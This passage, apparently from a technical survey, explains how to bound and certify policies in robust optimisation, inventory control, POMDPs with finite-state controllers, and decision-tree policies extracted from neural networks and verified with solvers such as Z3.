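A second way to obtain L keeps every outcome but weakens the constraints. Kuhn, Wiesemann and Georghiou introduced it in *Primal and Dual Linear Decision Rules in Stochastic and Robust Optimization* (2011). We assign probabilities to the outcomes, multiply each constraint by a non-negative weight that may vary with z, and average over all outcomes. A policy that satisfies the constraint in every outcome also satisfies each of these averages. If we used every possible weight function, the averages together would be as strict as the original constraints. Kuhn and colleagues use only affine weight functions, which is why researchers call the method a dual linear decision rule. This makes the averaged conditions easier to satisfy, so the minimum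 L is at most V. Under a mild condition, computing L is a tractable convex problem.

For the two sites, without early deliveries, we can multiply both delivery constraints and the cost by the same price p(z), scaled to average 1. This shows that V is at least the average of p(z)(z₁ + z₂). If all outcomes in the triangle of possible demands are equally likely, the best affine price gives L = 0.75. If the two extreme outcomes each have probability 1/2, a constant price gives L = 1. If all the probability is on the outcome with no demand, L = 0.

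A robust problem specifies no probabilities, so the designer can choose any of these distributions. Finding the best one is intractable in general. The table shows how the usual choices performed in the experiments of Hadjiyiannis and colleagues. Each number is the average gap between the affine rule's cost and the lower bound, as a percentage of the bound.

| Lower bound | Polyhedral sets | Balls |
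|---|---|---|
| True optimum, from all corners | 7.05% | not available |
| Outcomes taken from the affine rule | 10.27% | 18.76% |
| One outcome from a simple convex problem | 27.21% | 34.43% |
| Dual rules, equal probability on the outcomes taken from the affine rule | 22.77% | 37.17% |
| Dual rules, equal probability on all corners | 39.39% | not available |
| Dual rules, equal probability on the whole set | 45.61% | 47.73% |

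If a distribution covers only a finite list of outcomes, a policy that satisfies the constraints in each outcome also satisfies them on average. Keeping the outcomes themselves, as in the second row, must therefore give a bound at least as high as the one in the fourth row. Dual rules are a better fit for problems with known probabilities, because the distribution is then part of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues originally derived them for such problems.

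### Charging the agent for seeing the future

We can also relax the rule that the agent must act before it knows what will happen. If it sees the outcome in advance, we can find its lowest cost for each possible outcome by solving an ordinary optimisation problem. The highest of these costs is called the perfect-information bound. It is quick to compute but often low. In the example with early deliveries at 1 per unit and late ones at 2, a company that knows the demand always delivers early and pays at most 1, while V = 2.

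*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) adds a charge for using the information. The charge must average zero for every policy that doesn't look ahead. For example, suppose the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 1/2. We raise the price of an early delivery by 1 at the site that will need it and lower it by 1 at the other site. A company that can't see the future makes the same early deliveries in both outcomes, so it gains as much from the lower price in one outcome as it loses from the higher price in the other.

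A company that can see the future no longer benefits from it. An early delivery to the right site now costs 2, the same as a late one, and an early delivery to the wrong site is free but useless. The company pays 2 in both outcomes, so L = 2, which is exact.

The bound is valid because the best policy that doesn't look ahead has an average charge of zero. Its average cost including the charge therefore equals its average cost without it, which is at most its worst-case cost V. Allowing the agent to look ahead can only lower the average cost including the charge, so the lowest such cost is at most V. The charge also has to be the right size. If we changed the prices by c instead of 1, the bound would be 1 + c for any c between 0 and 1. With c above 1, the company would earn money on every useless delivery, and the bound would fall to minus infinity.

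The same argument applies to the setting of Brown, Smith and Sun, who worked with known probabilities and expected costs. It also applies when the agent can't see the full state, and the relaxation can then reveal the hidden state too.

### Letting a computer choose the charge

In the example, the charge for an early delivery to the first site is z₁ − z₂ per unit, which is a linear function of the outcome. Daryalal and colleagues search for the best charge of this form, which they call a Lagrangian dual decision rule. For each decision, they take a linear function of the whole outcome and subtract its average given what the agent has observed at that stage. The result averages to zero for any agent that acts only on its observations, so every choice of weights in the linear function gives a valid bound.

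If all the decisions are continuous and the charge can be any function of the outcome, the best bound equals V. Restricting the charge to linear functions or the decisions to whole numbers can leave a gap between the best bound and V. But the method still gives a valid bound when decisions are yes-or-no, whereas the dual linear rules of Kuhn and colleagues require continuous decisions.

The search chooses both the weights and the probabilities, and the problem is non-convex because it contains products of the two. Daryalal and colleagues alternate between two steps. First, they fix a charge and solve the problem of the agent who sees the future, which gives a valid L. Then they use the solution to compute an upper limit on the bound that any other charge could achieve, and pick the charge with the highest limit. A designer can stop after any round and keep the best L so far. If the uncertainty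 set is continuous, they start by drawing a finite sample of outcomes, which can lower the bound but can't make it invalid.

The method was tested on 32 location problems small enough to solve exactly. On average, the perfect-information bound was 13.8% below the true optimum, and the bound with a charge was 8.8% below it. Ordinary affine rules cost 8.7% more than the optimum on average, and the policies that leave some decisions open cost only 0.2% more. A designer who didn't know the optimum would have seen a gap of about 9% between the better policies and the bound with a charge, nearly all of it because the bound was too low.

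No exact optimum was available for the 83 larger location problems. Daryalal and colleagues got an average gap of 27% with affine rules and the outcomes taken from them, and 17.3% with their own policies and bounds. The lower bound rose by 7% on average. About half of the increase came from taking the outcomes from the better policy instead of the affine rule, and the rest came from the charge. The search for a charge is slow. After ten hours, it was still more than 5% from its own optimum in 39 of the 83 problems.

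The charge sometimes makes no difference to the bound. In a third set of experiments, a newsvendor with a limited budget orders several products over four to eight stages to maximise the worst-case profit, so the relaxation gives an upper bound. In ten of the 18 larger problems, the bound with a charge was the same as the perfect-information bound. The gaps still fell from 50–9,692% to 4–46%, but mostly because the new policies guaranteed higher profits. The 9,692% gap arose because an affine rule could guarantee a profit of only 24, while the upper bound was 2,383.

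### A certified ratio for two simple inventory policies

A better lower bound can improve a policy's guarantee without any change to the policy. Tong and Xu (2026), in *Improved Asymptotic Approximation Guarantees for Continuous-Review Lost-Sales and Dual-Sourcing Inventory Models*, study a shop whose customers arrive at random times and each want one unit. If the shop has no stock, it loses the customer and pays a penalty p. Each unit in stock costs 1 per unit of time, and orders arrive after a fixed lead time L. (Here L is the lead time, not a lower bound.) The best policy can depend on the arrival date of every outstanding order, which makes it hard to compute.

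The shop chooses between two simple policies. A base-stock policy orders a new unit after every sale, so the units in stock and on order add up to the same target. A constant-order policy orders one unit at regular intervals, regardless of sales. Tong and Xu compare the cheaper of the two with the lowest long-run average cost of any policy that doesn't know the future. They let the penalty p and the lead time L grow together, with L = αp for a fixed α, and prove that for every α, the ratio of the two costs is at most 1.248977 in the limit.

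Every order that arrives within one lead time was placed before that period began, so these deliveries can't respond to demand during the period. Over the long run, the average stock must also be the same at the start, the middle and the end of such a period. Together these facts mean that a shop can't have both very low stock and very few lost sales. Tong and Xu express the limits as twelve inequalities between u, a scaled measure of average stock, and v, a scaled measure of lost sales. One of them, rounded to four decimal places, is

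0.3537u + 0.5068v ≥ 0.4794.

We rounded the numbers on the left up and the number on the right down. Since u and v can't be negative, this makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so it remains true for every policy. Tong and Xu always round in the direction that loosens the inequality, and they use exact fractions, so numerical errors can weaken the result but can't make it false.

The twelve inequalities, together with u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, define a region with 13 corners. The scaled cost is √α·u + v/√α, so its minimum over the region lies at a corner and gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. To cover every α from 0.002 to 0.69787, Tong and Xu divide the range into 100 intervals. Within each interval, they hold the base-stock policy's scaled target fixed, so the ratio of the policy's cost to the cost at any given corner is highest at one of the two ends. This leaves 2,600 ratios to check,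 and the largest is below 1.248976725.

For α above 0.69787, the scaled cost of the constant-order policy stays at √2. The optimal cost can't fall as the lead time grows, so the lower bound on it at α = 0.69787 also holds for these larger values. A separate argument covers smaller values of α.

In 2022, Xin proved a factor of 1.79 for the same two policies. His lower bound used only the total demand over a lead time and ignored the average stock in the middle. At α = 0.69787, the scaled cost of the base-stock policy is about 1.4142. Dividing this by the old lower bound of 0.7906 gives a ratio of 1.789, and dividing it by the new bound of 1.1324 gives 1.249. With only three of the twelve inequalities, the certified factor would be 1.392, and with six it would be 1.252.

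The computation certifies only the arithmetic. A written proof, which also relies on results by Xin, connects the twelve inequalities to the inventory problem. The MDP certificates described earlier, by contrast, have a soundness proof checked in Isabelle/HOL. The factor is also a general bound that holds in the limit. Tong and Xu don't show how large the penalty must be before the ratio falls below 1.25 or even comes close, so the result doesn't certify any actual shop's plan.

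We can use the same paper's formulas to compute an instance bound for a particular shop. Suppose one customer arrives per day on average, orders take two days and a lost customer costs 20. The best base-stock target is five units. The shop then has 3.07 units in stock on average and loses 3.7% of its customers, for a total cost of 3.81 per day. Xin's lower bound for this shop is 2.83, so the policy costs at most 35% more than necessary.

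Tong and Xu computed such bounds for 27 problems with penalties between 20 and 10,000, and all were below 1.783. The three problems with a penalty of 10,000 had bounds of 1.43, 1.77 and 1.78. According to Tong and Xu, Hu proved in 2026 that the best base-stock policy costs at most √2 (about 1.414) times as much as necessary for every lead time and penalty. This general bound is tighter than the instance bounds for those three problems, but looser than the small shop's instance bound of 1.35.

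## Small memory when the agent cannot see the full state

The owner of the shop with lost sales can see her stock and every order on its way, but a robot with a noisy sensor can't see everything that matters. Its best action may therefore depend on every reading it has taken. A designer can keep the policy short enough to check by giving the robot a small, fixed number of memory states instead of the full history.

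### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function O, where O(s) is what the agent observes in state s. States with the same observation have the same available actions. This definition also covers noisy sensors, because we can make the latest reading part of the state.

The agent's belief is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes z. For each state s′ with observation z, the new belief is

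b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s)·P(s, a, s′) / P(z | b, a),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and P(z | b, a) is the probability of observing z. All other states get probability zero. The 61% chance of waiting mail that we calculated for the office robot was a belief.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future. We can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, the belief MDP, in which the agent always sees the current state. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) note in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* that the best achievable value is the same in the belief MDP and the original POMDP.

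The belief MDP is difficult to work with because it is usually infinite. Suppose an agent must start a machine that isn't ready yet. Each time the agent waits, an unready machine becomes ready with probability 1/2, but the agent can't observe the change. It can press the start button only once. After n waits, the machine is still unready with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every wait produces a new belief. Pressing the button then succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. By waiting longer, the agent can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy achieves 1. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) uses an example with the same numbers.

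### Why no program can check every policy

If the number of stages is fixed, a program can in principle try every deterministic policy, since there are finitely many. But many safety properties have no time limit. In the 2020 paper, Bork and colleagues ask whether every policy reaches a set of bad states with probability at most λ, however long it takes. They cite a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that this problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every POMDP.

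If some policy exceeds λ, it does so within a finite number of steps, so a program that tries all policies for one step, then two, and so on will eventually find it. If no policy exceeds λ, this search never ends. Because the problem is undecidable, any other correct method must also fail to prove that no policy exceeds λ for some POMDPs where this is true.

A designer can avoid undecidability by discounting later events, but the calculation then understates the risk of late failures. With a discount of 1% per step, a failure at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a failure at the start.

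Limiting the policy's memory is another option, but only for the designer's own agent, because an attacker does not have to obey the limit. Assuming that an attacker can see the full state, however, is too pessimistic. In Mastermind, a player who could see the secret code would always win immediately. In the Crypt benchmark, a policy that sees the hidden state reaches the target with probability 1, while the best policy based on observations reaches it with probability 0.33.

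### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller consists of

- a finite set N of memory states, one of which is the initial state;
- an action rule γ, where γ(n, z) gives the probability of each action in memory state n after observation z;
- an update rule δ, where δ(n, z, a) gives the probability of each next memory state after action a.

A controller with one memory state reacts only to the current observation, so it is memoryless. A controller is deterministic if all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

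Running the controller on the POMDP produces a Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, n) of a model state and a memory state. The chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

Σₐ γ(n, O(s))(a) · P(s, a, s′) · δ(n, O(s), a)(n′).

For example, if the controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to s′ with probability 0.6, and the controller then moves to n′ with probability 0.5, that action contributes 0.15 to the probability of moving to the pair (s′, n′). With k memory states, the chain has k times as many states as the POMDP. A model checker can find the probability of reaching a goal by solving one linear equation for each pair of POMDP state and memory state.

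In *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019) apply the same construction to objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Finding the best unrestricted policy for these objectives is undecidable too, so they search for controllers with limited memory that reduce an upper bound on the risk.

Researchers define memory differently. Some let the controller update its memory after seeing the next observation, while the definition above uses the observation before the action. Others let the action depend only on the memory state, so a controller with one memory state can't react to observations. Whether two memory states are enough therefore depends on the definition.

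### Two actions in the right order

Suppose an agent must play action a and then action b, and any other order fails for good. It sees the same observation throughout.

A deterministic policy without memory repeats the same action, so it never succeeds. A randomised policy without memory that plays a with probability p at each step succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, at p = 1/2. A controller with two memory states plays a in the first, then moves to the second and plays b, so it always succeeds.

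In this example, a fully adaptive agent would always know the state, because it could work it out from its own past actions. The memoryless agent fails only because it can't tell whether it has already played a.

For deterministic controllers, no fixed amount of memory guarantees a small loss. Suppose the agent must play a k times and then b. A deterministic controller with k memory states must repeat a memory state before it plays b. It then cycles through states in which it plays a, so it never succeeds, while a controller with k + 1 memory states always succeeds.

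Randomness can sometimes replace memory. In the machine example, an agent without memory can press the button with probability p at each step and wait otherwise. It succeeds with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). With p = 0.01, it succeeds 98% of the time but waits 99 times on average. A deterministic controller with eight memory states can count seven waits and then press, which succeeds 99.2% of the time. It is also easier to test because it behaves the same way every time.

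### Searching for a controller by choosing parameters

In the two-action example, the probability p is an unknown that the designer can choose. A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in such unknowns. With one memory state, the chain moves from the start to the second state with probability p, and from there to success with probability 1 − p. The same p appears in both places because the two states have the same observation.

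With two memory states, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of playing a in each, and let q be the probability of staying in the first memory state after playing a there. The agent succeeds with probability

p₁[q(1 − p₁) + (1 − q)(1 − p₂)].

This equals 1 when p₁ = 1, q = 0 and p₂ = 0, which is the controller we found above.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, proved that this correspondence holds for any POMDP and any k. Each valid choice of parameters corresponds to a controller with k memory states, and each such controller to a choice of parameters. They also proved that, conversely, any chain in which every parametric transition has probability p or 1 − p for some parameter p comes from a POMDP with a memoryless controller. For these chains, choosing the parameters is exactly as hard as finding a controller.

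Limiting the memory makes the search decidable, but it is still as hard as deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of memory states. With k memory states and A actions, each observation needs k(A − 1) parameters for choosing actions and k(k − 1)A for updating the memory. With two actions, the total per observation is 1 parameter for one memory state, 6 for two and 120 for eight.

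Junges and colleagues searched for good parameters using particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial solutions move towards the best ones found so far, and a method based on convex optimisation. Neither method has to find the best controller, because a model checker can determine whether a candidate meets the requirement.

Proving that no controller of a given size meets the requirement requires a different method, such as parameter lifting. This method takes a range of values for p and lets each state use the value in that range that gives the highest success probability. The parametric chain then becomes an ordinary MDP, whose maximum success probability is an upper bound for every p in the range. For the full range from 0 to 1, the start state in our example would use p = 1 and the second state p = 0, which gives a useless bound of 1. If we divide the range into ten equal intervals,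 the highest bound is 0.3. With 100 intervals it is 0.255, close to the true maximum of 0.25.

The table combines both kinds of result from the experiments by Junges and colleagues. The aim is a low expected cost in the first three problems and a high probability of success in the last. In the column for one memory state, one end of each range is the value achieved by a controller that the search found, and the other is a proven bound that no memoryless controller can beat. The last column comes from programs that put no limit on memory.

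| Problem | One memory state | Small controller | No limit on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and unload, 16 states | 82 to 82.5 | At most 10.6 with two memory states, found in 9 s | 10.5 |
| Maze, 16 states | 10 to 25 | At most 5.2 with four memory states, found in 7 s | 5.11 to 5.23 |
| Grid, 17 states | 5 to 5.5 | At most 4.15 with two memory states, found in 7.4 s | 3.97 to 4.13 |
| Slippery grid, 17 states | 0.928 to 0.94 | At least 0.929 with two memory states, found in 4 s | 0.93 |

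In the loading problem, a second memory state removes nearly all of the loss. In the slippery grid there was almost nothing to gain.

More memory can make a good controller harder to find, even though the larger family includes all the smaller controllers. In the maze, the swarm took 93 seconds to reach a cost of 5.2 with four memory states and 219 parameters, but with eight memory states it did not reach it within the 30-minute limit. The time in the table is for a simpler controller that works as a counter. It can only stay in its current memory state or move to the next, which leaves 81 parameters. For a network problem with 2,729 states, neither search method reached the most demanding target with any of the controllers tried.

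The parameters also show how precisely a designer must implement a controller. In the example with two actions, any p between 0.28 and 0.72 gives a success probability above 0.2, so a slightly inaccurate randomiser still meets a requirement of 0.2. Junges and colleagues call such a set of acceptable controllers permissive.

### A value the agent can achieve

A proof that no controller with k memory states does better does not rule out a better controller with more memory or a better fully adaptive policy. To limit how much we could be losing relative to those policies, we need the two-sided bound described at the start, with an achievable value below the optimum and a value above it that no policy can beat.

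Any controller gives an achievable value. In 2022, Bork and colleagues obtained other achievable values by exploring the belief MDP up to some limit. At each belief on the edge, the agent switches to a fixed, simple policy. The method first computes this policy's value from each state of the POMDP. The policy's value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief. In the machine example, suppose exploration stops after two waits and the simple policy is to press the button at once. The machine is ready with probability 3/4, so the value at the edge is 3/4. An ordinary model checker can solve the resulting finite MDP. The agent could carry out the solution, so its value is achievable.

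This technique is called a cut-off. Bork and colleagues also tested clipping, which removes a small amount of probability from a belief and scales the rest up to total 1, so that the result belongs to a fixed finite set of beliefs. Clipping assumes that the agent does as badly as possible from the removed part. In the machine example, removing the 1/4 chance that the machine is unready leaves certainty that it is ready. The value is then at least 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0, which is again 3/4.

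Clipping a belief requires solving a mixed-integer program to find the smallest amount to remove, and this is usually not worth the time. On a network problem with about 200,000 states, clipping raised the running time from 290 to 6,640 seconds without improving the result. But on a problem where a robot must find out which rocks to collect, clipping lowered the guaranteed cost from 38 with cut-offs alone to the optimum of 20.

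### A value no policy can beat

Revealing the hidden state gives the simplest upper bound, as in the perfect-information bound. The 2020 method tightens this bound by revealing less. The designer chooses a finite grid of beliefs. Whenever the agent reaches a belief off the grid, the program writes it as a weighted average of nearby grid beliefs, picks one of them at random with those weights, and reveals the choice to the agent. The agent now moves only between grid beliefs, which form a finite MDP. Because extra information can't hurt an agent that uses it well, the optimal value of this MDP is at least as high as the value of any policy for the original problem.

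Suppose the office robot believes with probability 0.61 that mail is waiting and must say whether there is any. Its best answer is "yes", which is right with probability 0.61. If the grid contains only the beliefs 0 and 1, the robot learns the truth and the bound is 1. If we add 1/3 and 2/3, the robot's belief always moves to one of these two, and it can then be right with probability 2/3, so the bound is 0.667. A grid of 0, 1/2 and 1 gives the exact value of 0.61, although it has fewer points. Where the points lie can therefore matter more than how many there are. Bork and colleagues start with a coarse grid and refine it where it approximates the beliefs badly. They also stop exploring beliefs that can have little effect on the result.

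A POMDP with only nine states shows how large the gaps can be. If the agent could see the state, it would reach the target with certainty. The best memoryless policy reaches it with probability 0.578, and a policy that plays a different action in its first step reaches it with probability 0.639. A coarse grid gives an upper bound of 0.75 for any policy, and the optimum lies between 0.65 and 0.7.

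The next table shows achievable values and upper bounds for larger problems from the 2022 paper. The achievable values come from cut-offs alone, and the times are for computing only those values. The last column gives the largest possible loss as a share of the upper bound. Values are expected rewards for the network problems and probabilities of success for the others.

| Problem | Achievable value | Time | No policy exceeds | Largest possible loss |
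|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling, 208 states | 0.67 | under 1 s | 0.69 | 3% |
| Refuelling, 470 states | 0.45 | under 1 s | 0.51 | 12% |
| Drone, 384 observations | 0.79 | under 1 s | 0.94 | 16% |
| Drone, 761 observations | 0.86 | under 1 s | 0.97 | 11% |
| Network, about 20,000 states | 537 | 2.3 s | 558 | 4% |
| Network, about 200,000 states | 769 | 290 s | 819 | 6% |

In the drone problems, the agent must reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle that it can see only from nearby. For a slightly different version of the second drone problem, the 2020 paper reported an achievable value of 0.96 after a minute of exploration and an upper bound of 0.97, so most of the 11% gap probably comes from stopping the exploration early.

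The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A version of Crypt with about 70,000 states has a finite belief MDP, and exploring all of it gave the exact answer, 0.2, in 8.5 seconds. On the same problem, the refined grid still gave a limit of 0.94 after 30 minutes. On a grid world with only 17 states but infinitely many beliefs, the refinement ran out of memory. So it is worth checking whether the belief MDP is finite before approximating it.

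### Combining the two searches

A policy from belief exploration is also a finite-state controller, with one memory state for each explored belief, so it can have tens of thousands of memory states. A direct search finds much smaller controllers but can waste time on poor ones. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) alternates between the two methods, so that each can use the other's best controller.

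Belief exploration can use a small controller as the simple policy it follows where it stops unfolding beliefs. In one example, always playing the same action reaches the target in four steps on average, which is optimal, and the direct search finds this policy in under a second. Belief exploration alone unfolds 1,000 beliefs and still needs about 4.1 steps, because it chooses actions at random once it stops unfolding. With a better policy at that point, unfolding a few beliefs is enough.

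The direct search can also use a controller from belief exploration to decide which actions to try and how much memory to allow. In another example, the belief MDP has only nine states, but the best policy takes three different actions after the same observation, so a deterministic controller needs at least three memory states. The direct search covered about 20 billion candidates with 545 calls to a model checker. It found the best controller after 105 calls and used the rest to prove that no other controller with three memory states was better. With guidance from the belief MDP, it needed about a tenth as many calls in total and found the best controller after 23.

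The combination helped most on a problem that contains larger versions of both examples. The aim was to reach the target in the fewest steps, with a limit of 15 minutes. Belief exploration alone gave an expected 18,870 steps, and the direct search gave 8,223 with two memory states. Using that controller at the edge reduced belief exploration's expected steps to 6,471. Alternating between the two methods reached the optimum of 4,805.

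Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the combined method achieved values up to 40% better than the separate methods across the benchmarks. Some controllers were up to 100 times smaller and only slightly worse. The combined method can stop at any time and return its best controller so far. It doesn't show how far that controller is from the optimum, so the designer still needs an upper bound from the belief grid.

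A controller with few memory states can still be long, because it needs an action for every combination of memory state and observation. The larger version of Crypt has 6,678 observations, so a controller with two memory states needs a table of 13,356 entries, unless the designer compresses it, for example into a decision tree.

### One controller for several models

All these guarantees assume that the designer has the right POMDP. If several models with the same actions and observations are possible, we can check a controller by building a Markov chain for each model and taking the worst result. To search for a controller, we build a parametric chain for each model, using the same parameters throughout, and look for one set of parameter values that satisfies the requirement in every chain.

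Suppose now that the agent must play a and then b in one model, but b and then a in another. It doesn't know which model it is in, and a mistake is final. A deterministic policy can succeed in at most one of the two models, so its worst-case success probability is 0. A controller with three memory states can choose its first action by flipping a fair coin, remember that action, and then play the other. It succeeds with probability 1/2 in both models.

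We can prove that no policy does better if we assign each model a probability of 1/2 and treat the choice of model as part of the hidden state of a single POMDP. A policy's worst result can't be higher than its average, so the optimal value of this POMDP is an upper bound on the worst case. That value is 1/2 here, because every deterministic policy fails in at least one model and randomising can't raise the best average. The same argument works for any finite list of models and any probabilities, so the designer can also use a belief grid to bound the loss of a controller that has to work in all of them.

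Feedback can remove this loss with little memory. Suppose a wrong action turns on an error light and returns the agent to the start, and the light goes off after the next correct action. The following deterministic controller has two memory states:

| Memory state | Light | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | a | 2 |
| 2 | off | b | 1 |
| 2 | on | b | 1 |

If the right order is a and then b, the agent succeeds with its first two actions. If the order is b and then a, its first action, a, turns on the light. It then plays b, which turns the light off, and a, which completes the task. The controller always succeeds in both models. Memory state 1 with the light on never occurs in either model, so the table has no action for it. If the designer adds a third model in which the agent must play a twice, the controller wrongly plays b at the second step. The light comes on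 as the controller moves to memory state 1, and the table has no action for that combination.

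## Decision trees in place of neural networks and large tables

An agent that sees the full state of an MDP needs no memory, but its policy can still be too long to check or understand. A policy table has one row for every state, and many models have hundreds of thousands of states. A neural network trained by trial and error takes up less space, but a program that checks it has to account for the combined effect of many weights.

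A decision-tree policy picks an action through a short series of yes-or-no tests. Each inner node compares one feature of the state with a constant (for example, "Is the robot's x-coordinate at most 2?"), and each leaf names an action. A tree of depth k makes at most k tests. The states that reach the same leaf form a box in feature space, and the agent takes the same action everywhere in that box, so a program can check the policy box by box.

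### Copying a trained network

A simple way to turn a network into a tree is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to these examples. But one mistake can take the tree to states the network never visited, for which it has no examples. An older algorithm called DAgger solves this by letting the tree choose the actions during training, while the network labels each state with the action it would have taken.

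DAgger counts every mistake equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network, its teacher, from then on. Let V(s) be the expected total if it follows the teacher straight away. The weight of state s is

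w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of taking the worst action there once. VIPER repeats the following steps N times:

1. Play M games with the current tree, or with the teacher in the first round.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the examples, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.
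4. Fit a tree to this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.

At the end, VIPER returns the tree that does best in cross-validation. If a network gives a probability for each action and has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q.

### What the bound covers

The weights are based on an exact identity. If the tree takes action π(s) in state s, then V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) is what the teacher would lose by making the tree's choice once. The expected sum of these losses over the states the tree visits equals the tree's shortfall compared with the teacher.

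Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. For one choice of their parameters, the agent starts in the middle and has 30 steps to move left, right or down. Moving down through a door eight steps to the left earns 30 points, and reaching the right-hand end earns 29.5. The teacher goes to the door. A tree that always moves left agrees with the teacher on nine of its ten moves, but it walks past the door and scores nothing. A tree that always moves right disagrees on nine of its ten moves and scores 29.5. Its first eight moves lose no points, because the teacher could still turn back in time, and the ninth loses 0.5.

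The sum is hard to minimise because it isn't a convex function of the policy. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace the cost of the tree's own mistake with w(s), the cost of the worst possible one, and multiply it by a convex measure of disagreement with the teacher. For an algorithm that trains on this weighted error, which they call Q-DAgger, they prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The symbols have the following meanings:

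- π* is the teacher, and π̂ is one of the N policies that the algorithm produces.
- J(π) is minus the expected total reward of π from the initial state, so lower is better.
- T is the number of steps in a run.
- ε_N is the average weighted error per step, over the states visited in all N rounds, of the policy in the family that fits the teacher best.
- Õ(1) is a remainder that grows no faster than logarithmic factors.
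- δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. N must be of order ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest possible weighted error in a single state.

The corresponding bound for DAgger has uTε_N in place of Tε_N, where ε_N counts unweighted mistakes and u is the most reward that one mistake can lose. If one mistake can lose all later rewards, u grows with T and the bound grows with T². The bound for Q-DAgger grows only linearly with T if the policy is accurate in the states where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

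The corridor also shows a weakness of the weights. Moving down where there is no door ends the game, so the worst action lowers the total reward by 30 in every cell except the two ends. The cells between the ends therefore get equal weights, and training would favour the tree that always moves left, as DAgger would.

The bound doesn't apply to VIPER's trees. Its proof requires a training method that works on a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so Bastani and colleagues describe the tree-fitting step as a heuristic. The bound would also require an impractical number of rounds. In a task with 200 steps worth one point each, a mistake can lose about 200 points, so the number of rounds, N, would have to be on the order of 200² × 200², or 1.6 billion. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for the video game Pong. Evidence for a particular tree therefore has to come from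 checking that tree.

### Pong and a pole on a cart

Bastani and colleagues checked trees for four tasks. The table gives the number of nodes in each tree, including the leaves.

| Task | Tree | What the check covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes, before a repair | The paddle never misses, for every start in the upper half of the screen | Under 5 s |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, with a linear approximation of its motion | 1.5 s |
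| Bringing the cart and pole to rest | 3 nodes, with linear rules at the leaves | The system settles from every start within 0.03 of rest, with a polynomial approximation of its motion | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far each of five states can change before the action changes | Under 3 s per state |

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to return the ball. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step. If a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, the paddle never misses, because the same argument applies after each return. The ball and paddle move linearly while the state stays in one box of the tree and the ball doesn't bounce, so the claim can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Bastani and colleagues gave this formula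 to Z3, a solver that either finds values violating the claim or proves that none exist.

Z3 found a violation, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. From some starting positions near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth and can fail to hit the ball. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. The original network doesn't fail from the same starting position, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it fails from others.

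The safety and stability proofs for the cart are weaker because its motion isn't linear. The safety proof covers only ten steps, and both proofs apply only to an approximation of the dynamics. Neither the first network nor the tree copied from it brought the system to rest, even though both had perfect scores for keeping the pole up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree using a different teacher, a linear-quadratic controller like those described earlier. For this tree, they computed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at rest and always falls as the system moves. The stability check involves only the leaf that contains the rest position, so it checks a single linear rule.

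For Atari Pong, they had no equations of motion, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured robustness, which is the distance from a state to the nearest box where the tree chooses a different action. A linear program finds the distance to each box. They also ran Reluplex, a verification tool, on a neural network for the same game. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour. Robustness doesn't show that an action is good, since a tree that never moves the paddle is robust in every state.

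The weights made the Pong tree much smaller. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the maximum score of 21, about ten times as many as VIPER, and checking the robustness of one state took 36 to 40 seconds. Trees can still become large on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 4% less reward than its teacher, and Bastani and colleagues did not report verifying it.

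### The best small tree for a known model

A small decision tree that copies a complicated teacher can waste its few tests on details that hardly affect the outcome. A designer who has the MDP can instead search for a good tree directly. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a maze. A robot starts in the lower left corner and tries to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, but each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell.

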